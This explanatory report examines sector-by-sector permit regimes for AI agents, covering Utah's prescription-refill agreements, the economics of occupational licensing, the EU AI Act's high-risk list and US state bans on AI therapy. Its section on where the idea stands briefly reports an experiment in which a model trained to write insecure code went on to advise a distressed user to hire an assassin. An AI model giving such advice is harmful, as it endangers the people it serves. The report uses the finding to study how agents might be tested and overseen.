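# Sector-by-Sector Permits for AI Agents That Do Workers' Jobs

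## What a permission regime for AI workers is

A permission regime for AI workers is a set of rules that forbids AI systems to do a kind of work until a public authority allows it. It follows the way governments already admit people to jobs. An occupational license lets a person practice medicine or wire houses, usually after training and an examination. A work visa lets a foreigner take a job, often one job with one employer for a fixed time. Under a permission regime, a company would need one permit to have an AI system draft wills and a separate permit to have it approve loans. Sector gating means granting or refusing permission by sector, occupation or task. A permit is the authorization, whatever a particular law calls it.

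The idea is mostly a proposal, but a few narrow versions already operate. The one for prescription refills in Utah is the easiest to follow.

### Who must say yes to a refill

According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), Utah signed an agreement in spring 2026 that lets an AI system run by the company Legion Health renew a patient's antidepressant prescription, but not diagnose the patient or start a treatment. The Utah Office of AI Policy, the state agency that negotiates these agreements, says the agreement lasts 12 months and limits the system to maintenance drugs that are not controlled substances.

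Several people have to agree before the patient gets the pills. A clinician must have written the original prescription, and the office must have signed the agreement with Legion. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must sign too, and here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. In the first phase of a refill pilot, a licensed physician reviews every renewal. In the next phase, the system may send renewals straight to a pharmacist, who can still refer any of them to a physician. A physician's name goes on the order either way.

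The state medical board does not have to sign these agreements. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of an earlier agreement, with the company Doctronic, only after the fact. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, but agreements still require only the signatures of the office and the division.

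Utah calls its permit a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that relaxes an existing rule for one AI product under set conditions. A product needs an agreement only if a rule restricts it. Utah reserves prescribing to license holders, so an AI system that prescribes needs one, while a system that writes advertising copy faces no comparable rule. The office says its program is open to any regulated field, so it does not cover unregulated work. A government that wanted to require such permits for AI agents in marketing or software would first have to close those fields to them.

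### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans, and acts through tools with little human review of each step. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) borrows the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent has to work out the rest, including whom to buy from and what to charge.

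A smaller case shows why agents fit awkwardly into a list of occupations. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. Months later, improved models with better oversight did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same setup at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the losses are weak evidence about current ones. It is still relevant that a single agent did the work of a buyer, a sales clerk and a bookkeeper. Good results in one office also did not carry over to another, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on an entry test.

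By this definition, Utah's systems are barely agents. Nolla Health says its acne system, one of the newest, can only choose among treatment pathways that people approved beforehand (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Evidence from Utah is therefore about tightly scripted automation, and it should carry less weight when applied to a system that can be told to make a million dollars.

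An agent has a developer, a deployer and a principal. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the business that uses it, for clients or for itself. The principal is the person or company on whose behalf it acts. When a traveler uses an agent to buy a plane ticket, the traveler is the principal. The principal is less obvious when the task is a prescription refill. The system acts for Legion much as an employed nurse acts for a clinic, but the patient may well think it acts for them. European Union law divides the developer role between the provider of the underlying model and the provider of the system built on it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what these companies know about each other's work. This matters for permits because the business applying for one may know little about the model in its product.

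### Five legal tools

People who want AI agents "licensed" may have any of five legal tools in mind. Each rests on a different check.

| Tool | What the authority checks | Who holds it | How the holder loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity, and who answers for the registrant | A person or a firm | The entry lapses, or the registrar strikes it for false or missing details |
| Certification | Quality against a standard, when the applicant asks for it | A person, a firm or a product | The certifier withdraws the mark; the work may go on without it |
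| Occupational license | Training and, usually, an examination | An individual practitioner | A board suspends or revokes it; the work must stop |
| Work visa | Identity, the job, the employer and often whether the quota has room | A foreign worker, often tied to one employer | The term ends, the job ends, or the worker breaks a condition |
| Product approval | Evidence that a device is safe and works for its stated use | The manufacturer | The regulator withdraws the approval |

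The word "license" causes much of the confusion. Bovell's *Should AI Agents Require a License?* proposes a license for agents that spend money, sign contracts or move assets. A private body modeled on the Visa card network would confirm that the agent's owner is a real legal person and link the agent to that owner. An airline would have to check that the agent's license is valid before selling it a ticket, and the owner would lose the license for fraud. The scheme would not test how well the agent books flights. In the table's terms, this is registration with a power of revocation, and it applies to agents based on their autonomy, regardless of sector.

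Rules about which titles an AI system may use are separate from rules about which work it may do. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) describes a California law, Assembly Bill 489, that bars AI systems from using terms that imply a health-care license or certificate. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *AB 489* (2025), classes this as title protection, which reserves certain words for people who have shown their competence. A chatbot can comply by no longer calling itself a nurse, but the licensing acts determine whether it may continue to do a nurse's work.

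Those acts presuppose a human being. Revoking a doctor's license takes away their livelihood, and the threat of revocation disciplines every other doctor. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose, so the threat works only if it puts a company's income at risk.

The Utah agreements are more like visas. Each covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks. The first term can last up to 12 months, with at most two 12-month extensions, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Nolla's pilot is also limited to 100 patients in its first stage and 500 in its second. The office says an agreement does not license a company to practice a profession.

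Utah cannot decide by itself whether an AI system that does a doctor's work needs product approval. In the United States, the states license professionals and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, and such a system could fall under both. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state program can waive state requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. Utah says its agreements change only state rules and do not affect the FDA's jurisdiction, which is accurate but does not answer Gerke's question.

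One agent may need several of these tools at once. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to register as a business in Utah and to obtain every other federal, state and local permit its activities need.

### Three aims

Someone designing a permission regime has to know what it is for, and there are three candidates.

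Protecting clients is the traditional reason for licensing people. In *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians*, Chopra (2026), writing as head of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, credits licenses with creating trust, maintaining quality and making someone accountable when things go wrong. A regime can also protect human workers from competition. California has shown some interest in that aim. Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in fall 2026 meant partly to protect workers from job losses. The third aim is to slow or contain capable agents as such. Hadfield and Koh ask whether some agents might be too dangerous to let into markets at all, given how poorly people can monitor and control them.

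These aims can lead to opposite decisions about the same agent. If an agent keeps books with fewer errors than any human bookkeeper, at a hundredth of the price, an authority that protects clients should admit it. But an authority that protects bookkeepers has its strongest reason yet to ration it or keep it out, because it is so good. An authority worried about containment would focus less on the bookkeeping than on what else the underlying model can do once it has access to thousands of companies' accounts.

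These purposes call for different instruments. An examination helps clients but does little for displaced workers, who would need a quota or a levy to benefit from the regime. Containment requires control over the model and what it can access, and a permit for one occupation probably provides little of either. Utah's program is meant to help clients, including people who now go without care, and the state presents the Legion agreement as a response to a shortage of mental health services. The program's results can therefore provide little evidence about whether permits would save jobs or contain AI models.

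### Where the idea stands

Hadfield and Koh argue for licensing agents by sector, starting from the problem of incomplete contracts. A developer cannot fully specify what an agent should pursue, just as an employer cannot write down everything an employee should do. People fill the gaps from shared norms, but an agent's behavior is hard to predict, especially when it deals with other agents. Hadfield and Koh therefore expect governments to want minimum standards for how developers train and test agents, and they suggest that "a digital analog of occupational licensing may be necessary for market efficiency." Agents in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure would need specialized training, and they might have to work only on approved platforms where someone can monitor them.

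The suggestion takes up a few sentences in a chapter meant to stimulate research, and it leaves open whether a public or private body should issue the licenses. As an argument from market efficiency, it supports keeping out unreliable agents but gives no reason to ration reliable ones. Hadfield and Koh also cite an experiment that poses a difficulty for the suggestion. Researchers further trained a model to write insecure code, and the model then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. If training for one behavior can change such unrelated behavior, specialized training for legal work does not guarantee good behavior in general, and a licensing body would have to test an agent well outside the sector it was meant to enter.

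As of early December 2026, no government is known to have a general permission regime for AI agents in force, and no known pending bill would create one. The concrete schemes are mainly medical: Utah's agreements and proposals to license clinical AI systems. Elsewhere, legislators have mostly regulated particular uses. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) surveys bills aimed at employers, health-care providers, attorneys and others. One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, would forbid employers to fire or discipline anyone solely on the output of an automated system, but it would not limit the use of AI to do workers' jobs.

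The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general law organized by field. It places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes eight areas of use, among them the administration of justice. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act and are not necessarily high-risk. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the Act will use conformity assessments modeled on product safety law, and no authority will open occupations to agents one by one.

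A legislature can also close a field to AI workers outright. A California bill would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026). Licensed therapists could still have used AI for limited support. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

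The veto may matter less than it seems, because California's regulator thinks existing law already bars AI from much of this work. Chopra's agency is examining whether some uses of AI amount to unlicensed practice, which means doing work reserved for license holders without a license. "There is no AI exception," Chopra said of the licensing rules in November, in remarks that EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026) relays from Reuters. The agency is considering lawsuits but has named no company. If courts accept this reading, every existing licensing law also bans unlicensed AI agents, and California has the prohibition that a permission regime needs. But Chopra's August post offers no procedure for an agent to qualify for a permit.

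## Deciding whether an occupation needs a permit

If California's regulator is right that licensing laws already apply to AI, legislatures have barred AI agents from many occupations without considering whether they should. Before extending such laws to agents, or writing new ones, a government needs to know why it licenses people and how well licensing has worked.

### Why governments license people

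The standard argument for permits starts with a client who cannot tell good work from bad before paying for it. Suppose a careful electrician needs $800 for a job and a careless one needs $500, and homeowners cannot tell them apart. Homeowners will then pay only for average quality. Careful electricians earn too little and leave, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Economists call this a lemons problem, after defective used cars. Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that it occurs generally in markets where buyers know less than sellers, and that a minimum standard can help in some of them. Metzger, who reworked the analysis for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the problem is general but concluded that it does not by itself justify a license.

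Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, adds a reason that concerns behavior after entry. Licensing forces practitioners to train, which makes good work easier and so gives them less reason to cut corners when clients aren't looking. This benefits clients who value quality highly, at the expense of those who would have settled for cheaper work. Total welfare may rise if clients cannot observe how much training a practitioner has. If they can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

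Some harms also fall on people who didn't hire the worker. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) give the example of construction, where passersby bear part of the risk and the builder's client has too little reason to pay for the passersby's safety.

### What licenses do to prices and quality

American states differ in which occupations they license. Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico does not. Kleiner and Soltas treat such differences as arbitrary and use them, with national survey data from 2015 onward, to estimate the effects of licensing.

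"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody, wages rise by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, while employment falls by 29 percent. Newcomers must first train for an average of about 1.4 years, and the higher wages make up for only about 60 percent of what that costs them. Clients value the work more, which offsets about 80 percent of the price increase. Overall, the occupation loses an estimated 12 percent or so of its surplus, the value that workers and clients together get from trading its services. Workers bear about 70 percent of the loss, and the clients' share is too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

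The employment figure is less certain than the wage figure. When Kleiner and Soltas compare only similar occupations within a state, the drop in employment shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. Their method also cannot cover doctors or lawyers, because every state licenses them. They expect licensing to raise welfare in those professions, but they are extrapolating from the pattern across other occupations. The 12 percent loss is therefore an estimate for occupations that only some states license, such as opticians and security guards.

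Stricter licensing mostly doesn't improve the quality of work, as far as researchers can measure. An Obama administration review, quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, linked stricter licensing to better quality in only 2 of 12 studies. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) examined transactions on a large home-improvement platform and found that stricter state requirements went with less competition and higher prices, but no greater customer satisfaction. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) studied the rule that raised the education requirement for certified public accountants to 150 credit hours. Fewer candidates, both strong and weak, entered the profession, and those who met the new rule were no better by the measures Barrios could find. At least half of the states have since opened routes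 that require less education, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*.

Midwives are the main exception. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) uses the staggered adoption of midwifery laws between 1900 and 1940 and finds that licensing cut maternal mortality by 7 to 8 percent. NBER's *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality* reports a stronger effect where the law required an exam or a degree from a recognized school. The results probably differ from those for accounting because the midwifery laws created a requirement where there had been none, for work in which mistakes could be fatal, while the accounting rule added more college for people who already had to qualify. A government considering permits for AI agents should ask whether its own rule would be more like the midwifery laws or the accounting rule.

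### Who sits on the board

Leland also warns that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the United States, professions usually do set their own. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, reviewed the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. For 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, the law requires that a majority of members be active license holders in the profession the board regulates. In practice, license holders have an even larger share of the votes, because some boards do not let their public members vote and others leave public seats empty.

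North Carolina's dental board had six dentists, one hygienist and one consumer member when it took action against non-dentists who whitened teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by active practitioners is open to antitrust suits unless the state actively supervises it. According to Allensworth, few states provide that supervision.

At least one AI company has already had trouble with such a board. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth describes a programmer in Tennessee who sold schools and hospitals a system for recognizing the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The state's board of alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a license. Getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up in that time.

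Boards have a serious defense, which is that only practitioners know what the work involves. In its April letter about Doctronic, the Utah Medical Licensing Board argued that refilling a prescription is less innocuous than it looks, because each refill is a chance to adjust the dose, catch a side effect or a new drug interaction, and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. Few legislators would have thought of this on their own. Allensworth agrees that boards are experts in their profession but objects that they are not experts in regulation or its effects on everyone else.

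Utah tried to draw on medical professionals' expertise without giving the medical board a veto. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot and called the board's role advisory. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the system before launch and that the pilot included many of the changes they suggested. All 11 signers of the letter were practitioners. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March list two public members, and neither signed. The letter could still be right. Data could settle its claim about refills, but the letter includes none, and doctors as a group stand to lose business if the claim is false.

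There is reason to expect such boards to be stricter with AI agents than with people. A new dentist adds one competitor in one town, whereas an agent with a permit could compete with every member of the board at once.

### Which reasons carry over to AI agents

Clients who have difficulty judging the quality of a human worker's services will also have difficulty judging an AI agent's, and the problem may get worse. Lovén (2026) observes in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that institutions used to rely on competent-looking work as a sign of a competent author. A well-organized legal brief, for example, was some evidence that its writer knew the law. AI systems can now produce competent-looking briefs at almost no cost, so a client can infer less from how a brief looks.

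The costs of licensing carry over less well to AI agents. Most of the loss that Kleiner and Soltas estimate falls on people whose wages do not repay their training. Copies of an AI agent do not each need schooling, and the developer pays for one test whose result applies to all of them, so the 12 percent figure is a poor guide to the cost of licensing agents. Licensing could still reduce competition, since a test that costs a large developer pennies per client may keep a small developer out.

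Copies also share their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, states that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. For example, if 1,000 doctors treat 1,000 patients each, and each doctor independently has a 1 percent chance of holding a dangerous belief about a common drug, about ten doctors will hold it and expose about 10,000 patients. If one AI system with the same 1 percent chance treats all one million patients instead, the expected number exposed is still 10,000, but there is a 99 percent chance that the system exposes nobody and a 1 percent chance that it exposes everybody.

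Shared errors make it more valuable to look for errors beforehand and to have someone who can stop the system afterward, but they do not make AI agents worse than doctors on average. They also mean that one correction repairs every copy. Using several different models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the models' answers correlate more with each other than with the truth, and that the problem is worse among larger models and models from the same company.

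Some philosophers and computer scientists think the alarm about everyone using the same algorithm is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), for example, questions whether sharing an algorithm makes the same applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere. But the paper is mainly about hiring. An applicant being rejected everywhere is a different problem from a drug error reaching a million patients before anyone notices, so the objection does little to weaken the case for testing a prescribing agent.

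Agents differ from people most in how they can be tested. Medical boards use a diploma as a proxy for skill because they can't watch a young doctor treat 3,000 patients before deciding whether to let the doctor treat any. They can do roughly that with an AI system. The Utah Department of Commerce has invited the medical board to look at how often Doctronic's decisions match a physician's and how often the system passes a case to a physician.

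If a system makes no dangerous mistake in n independent test cases, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean cases, that bound is one in 1,000, which is much more than a regulator can learn about a doctor from a diploma. But at a million refills a year, a system within that bound could still make up to 1,000 dangerous mistakes. The bound also applies only to the version tested and to cases like those in the test. Real cases can differ from the test cases, as they did for Anthropic's vending machines. A system that always agrees with physicians will also repeat their mistakes.

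Good measurement can weaken the case for a permit. In Shapiro's model, licensing does only harm once clients can observe how well trained a practitioner is. An agent's error rate is more useful to clients than its training, so if a regulator can publish that rate, the government needs another reason to require a permit. Clients might not understand the figures, for example, or the work might harm people who are not clients.

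### What a permit would certify

Lovén asks what a credential is for when the judgment it certifies is no longer scarce. A licensed physician still has to prescribe, but a model may have done much of the diagnosis, and the patient cannot tell from the license whose judgment they are getting. The limited number of license holders also keeps prices high even as the cost of the work collapses. Lovén proposes narrower credentials for particular AI-assisted workflows, audits of those workflows, or credentials that make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Aviation is a precedent for narrower credentials, since pilots need a rating for some types of aircraft as well as a general certificate.

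McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, identify accountability as something that stays scarce. People pay lawyers and physicians partly because these professionals answer for their judgment, which an AI system currently cannot do. The paper warns of "liability laundering", which in medicine could mean a doctor signing hundreds of AI prescriptions a day without really checking them.

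Both papers offer arguments and very little measurement, but they help to separate two functions of a license. A license is evidence that someone is competent, and it identifies a person who will answer for the work. A human doctor fills both roles. For an AI agent, a test can provide the evidence of competence, but a company or a professional has to answer for the work. A permit that covers only the test leaves clients without the accountability they used to get from a licensed person.

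### Liability, certification and disclosure

A permit is the most restrictive option available, and several critics of licensing would rather remove licensing requirements for people than extend them to AI. Their case is strongest where a less restrictive measure would be enough.

An advantage of relying on liability alone is that it forbids nothing in advance. A company can deploy an agent immediately and pays only if the agent does damage. Liability also applies to everyone, including those who never asked for permission. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a related argument in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). His agency oversaw more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum, and in his experience they came to protect the companies that held them. He wants a federal agency to enforce standards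 for the effects of AI, whoever provides it, which goes well beyond liability. He was arguing against licensing the largest models, but his worry about protecting incumbents applies to sector permits too.

Liability works badly when money cannot undo the harm or the company cannot pay. The company behind the AI system in the example above would owe compensation to a million patients. Clients who cannot judge the work may also never learn they have a claim.

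Voluntary certification lets clients choose whether to pay for assurance. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland himself acknowledged that it would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps. Certification also seems to restrict entry less. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, estimates that a license raises earnings four to six times as much as certification does. In Shapiro's model, however, practitioners may overinvest in training just to impress clients. The equivalent for AI would be a developer training its agent to pass the certifier's test.

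The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would go furthest, with states reforming or ideally abolishing occupational licenses so that workers displaced by AI can move into other jobs. Competing private certifiers would vouch for quality instead. In one study it cites, lighter licensing offset more than 90 percent of the damage that robots did to workers' ability to move up the income ladder, though the figure may not hold for AI. Abolishing an occupation's license would also remove that barrier for AI agents.

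Disclosure is the least restrictive of these tools. Farronato and colleagues found that customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to the platform's confirmation of a license. An AI agent with thousands of clients would collect reviews quickly. But patients, unlike homeowners checking whether their new tiles are straight, usually cannot tell whether another drug would have served them better, so reviews of a prescribing agent might mostly measure how pleasant it was to talk to.

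Another objection comes from a model by the economist Jonathan Berk, described in Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), in which even accurate public information about practitioners hurts consumers. In the model, prices already reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, and good practitioners can charge more once everyone knows who they are. That result depends on skill being scarce. A developer can copy a good agent as often as clients want it, so the objection is probably weaker for AI.

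### A procedure for three jobs

The Institute for Justice's *Occupational Regulation Defense Act*, a model law, puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Once a worker shows that a rule substantially burdens their occupation, the board must prove that the rule guards against a real harm and is the least restrictive way to do so. Some states ask similar questions before they create a license. According to the Mackinac Center, an analysis of nearly 500 such reviews found that 80 percent did not recommend one. The same burden of proof can be turned into four questions about AI agents:

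1. What harm would bad work do, and to whom? If nobody can name a harm that existing law leaves uncovered, leave the work open.
2. Can clients spot bad work cheaply and in time? If they can, and nobody else is at risk, leave the work open.
3. Could the company repair the harm with money, even if every copy of its agent made the same mistake? If so, rely on liability, and on certification for clients who want it.
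4. Can a regulator measure the agent's performance on realistic cases? If so, require a permit. If not, reserve the work for license holders, who may use AI as a tool.

Prescribing reaches the fourth question because a wrong drug can kill, the patient usually cannot tell that it is wrong, and no payment reverses a death. A regulator can measure renewals fairly easily by having physicians decide the same cases and comparing the answers, which supports a permit for renewals. New diagnoses are harder to score, since doctors disagree about them more and the outcome may take years to appear, so a permit for renewals should not extend to them automatically. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, has urged the Utah board to press for physician oversight of the Doctronic pilot. Its members have an interest in the outcome, but the procedure also supports physician oversight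 until the measurements are in.

The case for a bookkeeping permit usually fails at the third question. A small business may not notice a misclassified expense, and the tax authority and the bank also rely on the books. But someone can check the accounts against bank statements, and compensation can repair most of the damage. A harder case is the same error repeated in 50,000 companies' tax returns. Insurance might cover that, but if no insurer will, the case for a permit is stronger. American states generally let anyone keep books, though some reserve the title "accountant". Barrios's results give little reason to require more schooling of people, let alone to copy such a rule for agents. Auditing is different because investors who never hired the auditor rely on the opinion. An agent that can move money as well as record it is also different, but the danger there is theft or a runaway payment,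 which limits on its access to accounts would address more directly than a bookkeeping exam.

Copywriting needs no permit, and the second question settles this if the first does not. The client reads the copy before using it and can reject it. McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to compete most strongly in this kind of work, where outputs are standard and easy to review. False claims can hurt people who read an advertisement, but false advertising law already covers those claims, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A government that still wanted to keep AI agents out of copywriting would presumably be trying to protect copywriters' incomes, and a quota suits that purpose better than a permit.

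## Drawing the sector line and choosing who holds the permit

A legislature could define a permit by task, allowing an agent to renew prescriptions but not to diagnose patients. It could instead define the permit by occupation, such as physician, or by industry, such as health care. The choice hardly matters for a system that does one thing, but it matters a great deal for a general-purpose agent because its principal can ask it to do a different job at any time.

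### Industry, occupation or task

A company that sends aides to elderly people's homes might use one AI agent to run its office. In one morning, the agent could pay suppliers, write an advertisement, rank 60 job applicants, draft a service contract, and answer a client who writes that she hasn't slept since her husband died.

| The agent's work | Rule for an industry (health care) | Rule for licensed occupations | Rule for listed tasks |
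|---|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | Permit needed | Open | Open, unless the list includes moving money |
| Writing an advertisement | Permit needed | Open | Open |
| Ranking applicants | Permit needed | Open | Permit needed if the list includes hiring |
| Drafting a contract | Permit needed | Permit needed if drafting counts as practicing law | Permit needed if the list includes legal drafting |
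| Answering the bereaved client | Permit needed | Permit needed if the answer counts as therapy | Permit needed if the list includes emotional support |

An industry rule is the easiest to apply because the authority only has to know what business the deployer is in. But it requires a firm in a covered industry to have a permit for its agent to write an advertisement that a bakery's agent could write without one. It also doesn't cover the bereaved client if she writes to her phone company's agent instead.

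A rule that defines sectors by occupation can borrow definitions from existing licensing laws, which licensing boards already enforce. Its weakness is that occupations group tasks to suit human careers. Such a rule would leave out recruiting, because recruiters generally need no license, even though a biased ranking can keep good applicants from getting a job.

A task rule fits agents best because it can separate work that a regulator can measure well from work that it can't, even when the same person does both. But it requires a long list of tasks and leads to many disputes over borderline cases. An agent takes hundreds of small steps in a morning, and a deployer can try to split a restricted task into steps that each look harmless.

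### Listing what is closed or what is open

A government also has to decide whether to list the fields closed to agents or the fields open to them. Work that nobody thought to list is allowed under the first approach and prohibited under the second.

If the law lists only the closed fields, a dangerous new service stays legal until the legislature notices it. Listing the open fields instead would keep even harmless new services illegal until the legislature adds them, which could take years. General-purpose agents make this second problem much worse. On a strict reading, an agent could not suggest a birthday present until the legislature added gift advice to the list.

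A list of closed fields is better for protecting clients, because it leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to close a field. A list of open fields makes more sense if the aim is containment, because the worry then is about work that nobody foresaw. The European Union and the American states that have legislated so far list the fields they restrict and leave the rest unrestricted.

### How Europe's list treats an agent with many jobs

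Annex III of the EU's AI Act is the most developed list of tasks. It lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The duties of a provider whose system has a listed use include risk management, logging and human oversight.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common kinds of agents to these rules. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. An agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also judges someone's creditworthiness, and a customer service agent only if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance. The paper argues that an agent's legal position depends much more on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects than on its internal design.

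The home-care company's agent does both kinds of work. The Act has no separate category for agents. It classifies a system by its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold for everything has no single intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material promotes the agent for hiring.

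Under this reading, many of the agents that Gardhouse and colleagues describe as not necessarily high-risk would count as high-risk. According to Enzai, an AI governance company, a provider could not avoid this by dividing the work among several agents, because the draft treats a coordinating agent and its sub-agents as one high-risk system if together they work toward a high-risk decision. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that adding a human reviewer would not change the classification either. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

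The duties have also not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the start moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The Act generally exempts systems that reach the market before a cutoff date unless their design later changes significantly, so providers have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

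The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without new legislation, under conditions the Act sets. A list of closed fields needs a similar mechanism to keep up with agents.

### The verbs in American state laws

American states have gone further than the EU and banned AI from some work altogether. Therapy is the main example, and what AI may still do there depends on the verbs each law uses.

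The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, forbids any person or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed individual conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and to generate treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it "make independent therapeutic decisions", communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states".

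The agent's kind reply to the bereaved client might break this law. The act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, and its definition of therapeutic communication covers reassurance and empathy offered in a professional setting to someone in distress. The company would argue that it sells home care and never offered therapy, and it is hard to say who would win.

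The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) uses narrower wording. It forbids companies to make available an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also forbids them to state or imply that a system can provide such care. A general-purpose agent that consoles people when asked is probably outside the ban, as long as its provider makes no claims about therapy.

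Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states that restricted AI therapy that year: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Rhode Island's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the others are already in effect. The five laws differ in what they restrict. Tennessee's applies only to what a company claims. As LexBlog (2026) quotes it, a developer or deployer "shall not advertise or represent" that a system can act as a qualified mental health professional. Idaho passed a law on such claims in the same week, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Nebraska's law, described in Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*, also concerns how a service is presented.

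The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) applies its restrictions on practice to licensed therapists and others who may lawfully practice. For everyone else, it bans wording that presents an AI system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist. This is narrower than the prohibition on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's reports. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) restricts the work itself, as Illinois does.

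| State | Operative words | An AI agent advises a client | A therapist uses an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" | Forbidden if the advice is therapy | Allowed after review and approval |
| Nevada | "specifically programmed to provide" | Forbidden for purpose-built systems | Allowed for administrative work, such as session notes |
| Tennessee | "advertise or represent" | Not covered if nobody presents the agent as a qualified professional | Not covered |
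| Colorado | "provide, direct, guide" | Licensed therapists must take part in real time | Allowed after review and approval |
| Vermont | "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" | Forbidden unless a professional reviews and approves | Allowed after review and approval |

These laws are bans rather than permit systems, because none lets a developer gain general entry to the field by passing a test. A few contain limited exceptions. Vermont lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that the FDA has authorized. According to Orrick, Maine exempts AI that researchers use solely within an approved study and AI that certain federal health agencies have authorized. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada's law could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Trials would have to establish whether AI therapy is safe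 and effective, but the objection identifies a real flaw, since good trial results would not lift Nevada's ban.

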